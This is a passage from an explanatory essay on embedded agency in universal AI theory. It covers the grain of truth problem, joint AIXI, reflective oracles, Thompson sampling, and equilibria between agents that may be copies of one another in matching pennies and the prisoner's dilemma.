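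Adding Ann's missing best reply to Bob's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes Bob's beliefs, which may change his own best reply. Ann's hypotheses may not include his new reply, and adding it may change her best reply again. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large list of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it.

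John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many repeated games no list can meet all four of these conditions, which Wyeth and colleagues set out:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The list stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every random strategy on the list, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
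- Each player always has a reply on the list that is close to the best one.

Matching pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's coin with certainty, both would always win, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore be unpredictable, but a player who maximises her expected reward has no reason to randomise unless both sides look equally good.

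### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct way to put an agent into its own world model is to apply a universal prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Wyeth recalls once believing that this approach solved the problem. Each of joint AIXI's hypotheses predicts the agent's next action as well as its next observation. When the agent acts, the hypotheses that predicted that action gain weight, so the agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world.

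Joint AIXI chooses its actions by the same kind of uncomputable planning as AIXI, so its hypotheses may not include the process that generates its history. This might not matter, because the agent chooses its own actions and only has to predict observations, which may follow a simple rule.

Wyeth and Hutter examined the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint prior never settles on this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward repeatedly falls short of one by at least a fixed amount, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's prior can't fail this way, because it takes actions as inputs and gives the copying rule a fixed positive weight.

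Part of the trouble is that the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs run forever without producing any more output. Suppose the prior gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to no further output. Dividing the first two figures by their total raises the correct reward's probability to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this correction, the probability of the correct observation approaches one in any deterministic environment that a computer can simulate, whatever the actions are. So in the copying example, the uncorrected prior keeps assigning probability to the output stopping, rather than coming to assign a high probability to the wrong reward.

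They think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but this is an open problem. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat its prior. Their negative result therefore applies to a predictor facing an adversary, and joint AIXI may do better when it picks its own actions.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

AIXI and joint AIXI are both more computationally powerful than any of their hypotheses. A *reflective oracle* removes this mismatch by giving the agent and its hypotheses the same extra power.

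In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer alone. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. These answer questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

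Leike and colleagues show how this handles a contrary program. The program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If 1 − q is greater than one half, the oracle must answer yes, so q is one and 1 − q is zero. This is a contradiction.
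2. If 1 − q is less than one half, the oracle must answer no, so q is zero and 1 − q is one. This is also a contradiction.
3. So q is one half, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

A forecast of one half was also correct for the robot that turned left with probability 1 − p. The oracle makes the contrary program behave like that robot, because the program's answer to a yes-or-no question is now random.

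An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B, whose values V lie between zero and one. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. With true values of 0.61 and 0.58 the probability is 0.515, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the values are exactly equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good.

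A program with access to the oracle can therefore follow the best policy for any environment on the new list. Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture of all the environments on the list is also on the list. Each agent's hypotheses then include a world containing other Bayesian agents of the same kind, which solves the grain of truth problem for a list that includes every computable policy.

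They also prove that a program can approximate one of these oracles. At stage k, it guesses the answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs for k steps to check that the guesses are consistent, and goes back to try different guesses if they aren't. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the program can't compute how close they are at any stage.

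### How the oracle plays matching pennies

Suppose Ann and Bob know each other's programs and share a reflective oracle. Ann shows heads with probability p and Bob with probability q. Ann wants the coins to match, so heads is worth q to her and tails is worth 1 − q. The comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which equals q, and Ann asks the oracle whether q is greater than one half. Bob wants the coins to differ, so he asks whether 1 − p is greater than one half.

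If q were greater than one half, Ann would always show heads, and Bob would then always show tails, making q zero. If q were less than one half, Ann would always show tails and Bob heads, making q one. So q must be one half, and so must p, by the same reasoning. Each question therefore falls on the boundary where the oracle may randomise, and the only consistent answers are fair coin tosses, even though neither player set out to be unpredictable.

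This escapes Nachbar's result by violating his third condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy that uses the oracle is on that list, so in some round it takes an action that the contrary strategy will certainly not take.

Another impossibility result, published by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 2001, shows that the coin tosses depend on an exact tie between the values of heads and tails. If each payoff changes by a tiny random amount, the two values are almost certain never to be exactly equal. The players then don't randomise, so they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle can produce an exact tie through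 the way it divides the missing probability of programs that never finish. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the players' unpredictability depend on fine adjustments by the oracle they share.

There are many reflective oracles, and one player's oracle would not necessarily give correct answers about a program that consulted another player's. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

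### When the players don't know the game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to their agents when the game was known. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, point out that the earlier paper didn't prove this or construct the class of strategies it needed. They provide the proof and the class, and show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability, even though they know nothing about each other's strategy at the start.

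A grain of truth is not enough when the players must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two rounds in three and Bob wins one. Each is nearly certain that any departure from this routine would bring a reward of zero forever, so neither tries one. In fact, Ann would win every round if she always showed heads, and Bob would win every round if he showed tails, tails, heads. Both players give the true world positive probability, and both learn to forecast what they see.

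False beliefs of this kind do less harm when the game is known. Meulemans and colleagues explain that in repeated games with known payoffs and visible actions, players can be wrong about what would follow a move they never make, yet their play still exactly matches that of some Nash equilibrium. This doesn't hold in general when players have to learn their payoffs.

To remedy this, Leike and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws another. Eventually Ann will act on a hypothesis in which nothing terrible happens if she changes her routine. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches one in any computable game. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist.

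The players still don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur, which Leike and colleagues consider unavoidable. Convergence also doesn't mean that the players do well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two Thompson samplers may end up defecting forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Beliefs over universes

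In all these games, the players' hypotheses are still about an environment, with the agent's own policy kept separate. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent beliefs about whole universes instead. A universe λ assigns a probability to every history of actions and observations, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent forecasts with a weighted average of universes:

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) × λ(h)

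This average splits into two parts. The *self-model*, ρ(a | h), gives the probability of the agent's next action, and the *environment model*, ρ(o | h, a), gives the probability of the observation that follows. Both parts use the same weights, which the agent updates after every action and every observation. Self-AIXI keeps separate weights for policies and environments, so an action by itself does not change its environment weights.

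If the agent's prior gives the true universe positive weight, the agent's forecasts of its actions and observations both converge to the true probabilities. This is a strong requirement because the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the prior. A designer can't first find out which universe is true and then make sure the prior includes it, because changing the prior may change which universe is true.

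Meulemans and colleagues meet the requirement both with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They call the general theory *embedded universal predictive intelligence*.

The requirement also explains why the imitator at the five slot machines could grow more confident while losing. All its hypotheses described an expert who knew the best machine, rather than an imitator choosing from its own forecasts. If it had given some prior probability to the universe it was really in, it would have learned to forecast its own losses.

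### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Now let an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. It has four universes in mind, one for each pair of choices, and the payoffs are the same as before. The table shows two possible sets of initial weights:

| Agent | Other player | Agent's reward | Weights if the two are probably alike | Weights if they are unrelated |
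|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The first set of weights would suit an agent that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise expects a stranger who chooses by tossing a coin. If the agent cooperates, it rules out the two universes in which it defects. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so cooperating is worth 1.6. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Cooperating is worth more, so the agent cooperates. With the second set of weights, the agent learns nothing about the other player from its own action. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so it defects.

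With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the agent is more than 75 per cent sure that the other player will choose as it does. With an exact copy, the agent is 100 per cent sure, so it compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. An agent that treated its action as an intervention would defect under either set of weights, because the other player's probability of cooperating would stay at one half whatever the agent did.

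Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a universe connects a policy π with an environment ν by

log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of the universes containing that policy and of those containing that environment. For the universe in which both players cooperate, the first set of weights gives log₂(0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.68 bits. The second set gives zero. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the measure is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate.

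They argue that a universal prior connects the two without being instructed to, because it gives more weight to shorter descriptions. Suppose the shortest description of the agent's program takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated programs of this length takes about 2,000 bits to describe. A universe with two copies might take only 1,020, because the second program can be described as a repeat of the first. Copies needn't be the most likely case overall, since there are so many possible unrelated programs. But if the other player is a copy, the limit on the agent's total forecasting loss falls from about 2,000 bits to 1,020. The actual loss may be well below either limit, so the actual reduction could be smaller.

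### Equilibria between agents that may be alike

In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers different strategies on the assumption that the others' strategies stay the same. Two copies that both reason this way can't cooperate in a single round. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium, drawing partly on work by Wolfgang Spohn, the philosopher who argued that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their own choices.

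In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with the others'. An *embedded equilibrium* is defined using the actual connections instead of the believed ones. In repeated games, agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

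The difference matters when agents are wrong about how alike they are. Suppose two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and consider only the current round. Each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other is its copy and a 20 per cent chance that the other cooperates no matter what. Each values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so both cooperate. Both hypotheses predict mutual cooperation, so neither agent has any reason to change its mind. But if one defected by accident and saw the other cooperate, it would learn that it wasn't playing a copy and would start defecting on purpose.

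Here the false belief helps both agents, because each gets 2 per round instead of 1. Other false beliefs could hurt them. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that its copy cooperates only when the agent itself defects. It would act on that belief by defecting, and might never find out that the belief was false.

### Wyeth's version

Wyeth had independently developed a very similar agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, a few months earlier. It predicts actions and observations together, uses a reflective oracle so that its own policy is among its hypotheses, and treats its current action as evidence.

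The agents differ mainly in how far ahead they plan. Meulemans and colleagues define one agent that plans its whole future, ignoring its self-model, and others that plan k steps and leave the rest to the self-model. A k-step agent can improve on itself. Once its self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, searching another k steps amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on. Under some further assumptions, its behaviour approaches that of an agent that plans its whole future.

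Wyeth's agent plans only its current action, because he doesn't want it to assume that it will control the later ones. Like Self-AIXI, it can therefore learn to avoid rooms where radiation changes its actions. If the radiation only adds a small chance of some other action, the agent still picks the best action given that chance, but if it has lost control entirely, its choice makes no difference.

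Wyeth is less convinced than Meulemans and colleagues that joint beliefs matter. He shows that with a reflective oracle, the joint prior and Self-AIXI's two separate priors agree up to a constant factor, meaning that each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. In the long run, either kind of agent can learn what the other assumed. But a constant-factor difference can still change a single choice. In the table, the two sets of weights differ by at most a factor of 2.5, but one agent cooperates and the other defects.

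### What including itself costs the agent

With these constructions, a universal learner can include itself among its hypotheses and learn to predict other agents as capable as it is. But no computer can run such a learner exactly. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because a program can approximate it more easily than the original AIXI. They call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. Emmy, the agent who is smaller than her world, has to decide what is worth thinking about. Wyeth notes that an agent with AIXI's computing power would never need a calculator or scratch paper, and he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how limited agents should reason.

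The theory also depends on treating actions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. It makes cooperation between similar agents possible, and it matches how today's large predictive models work, since they estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason justifies studying such agents but doesn't show that they choose well. Someone who believes that the woman with the potassium deficiency should enjoy her banana will not accept that an agent should cooperate just because cooperating would be good news about its copy. The same framework could use interventions if the agent updated its weights on observations alone, but the agent would then defect against its copy.

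Actions that the agent never takes remain a problem. Both theories avoid dividing by zero by giving every finite history a positive probability, which is easy to do by including a hypothesis that everything happens at random. But as the agent learns to predict itself, the probability it assigns to some actions falls towards zero. Its predictions about what would follow those actions then depend on the hypotheses that still allow them. If the main remaining hypothesis is that its hardware has failed, the agent may misjudge those actions, like the robot that expected to crash if it turned right. Wyeth lists what happens to such an agent's choices as an open problem.
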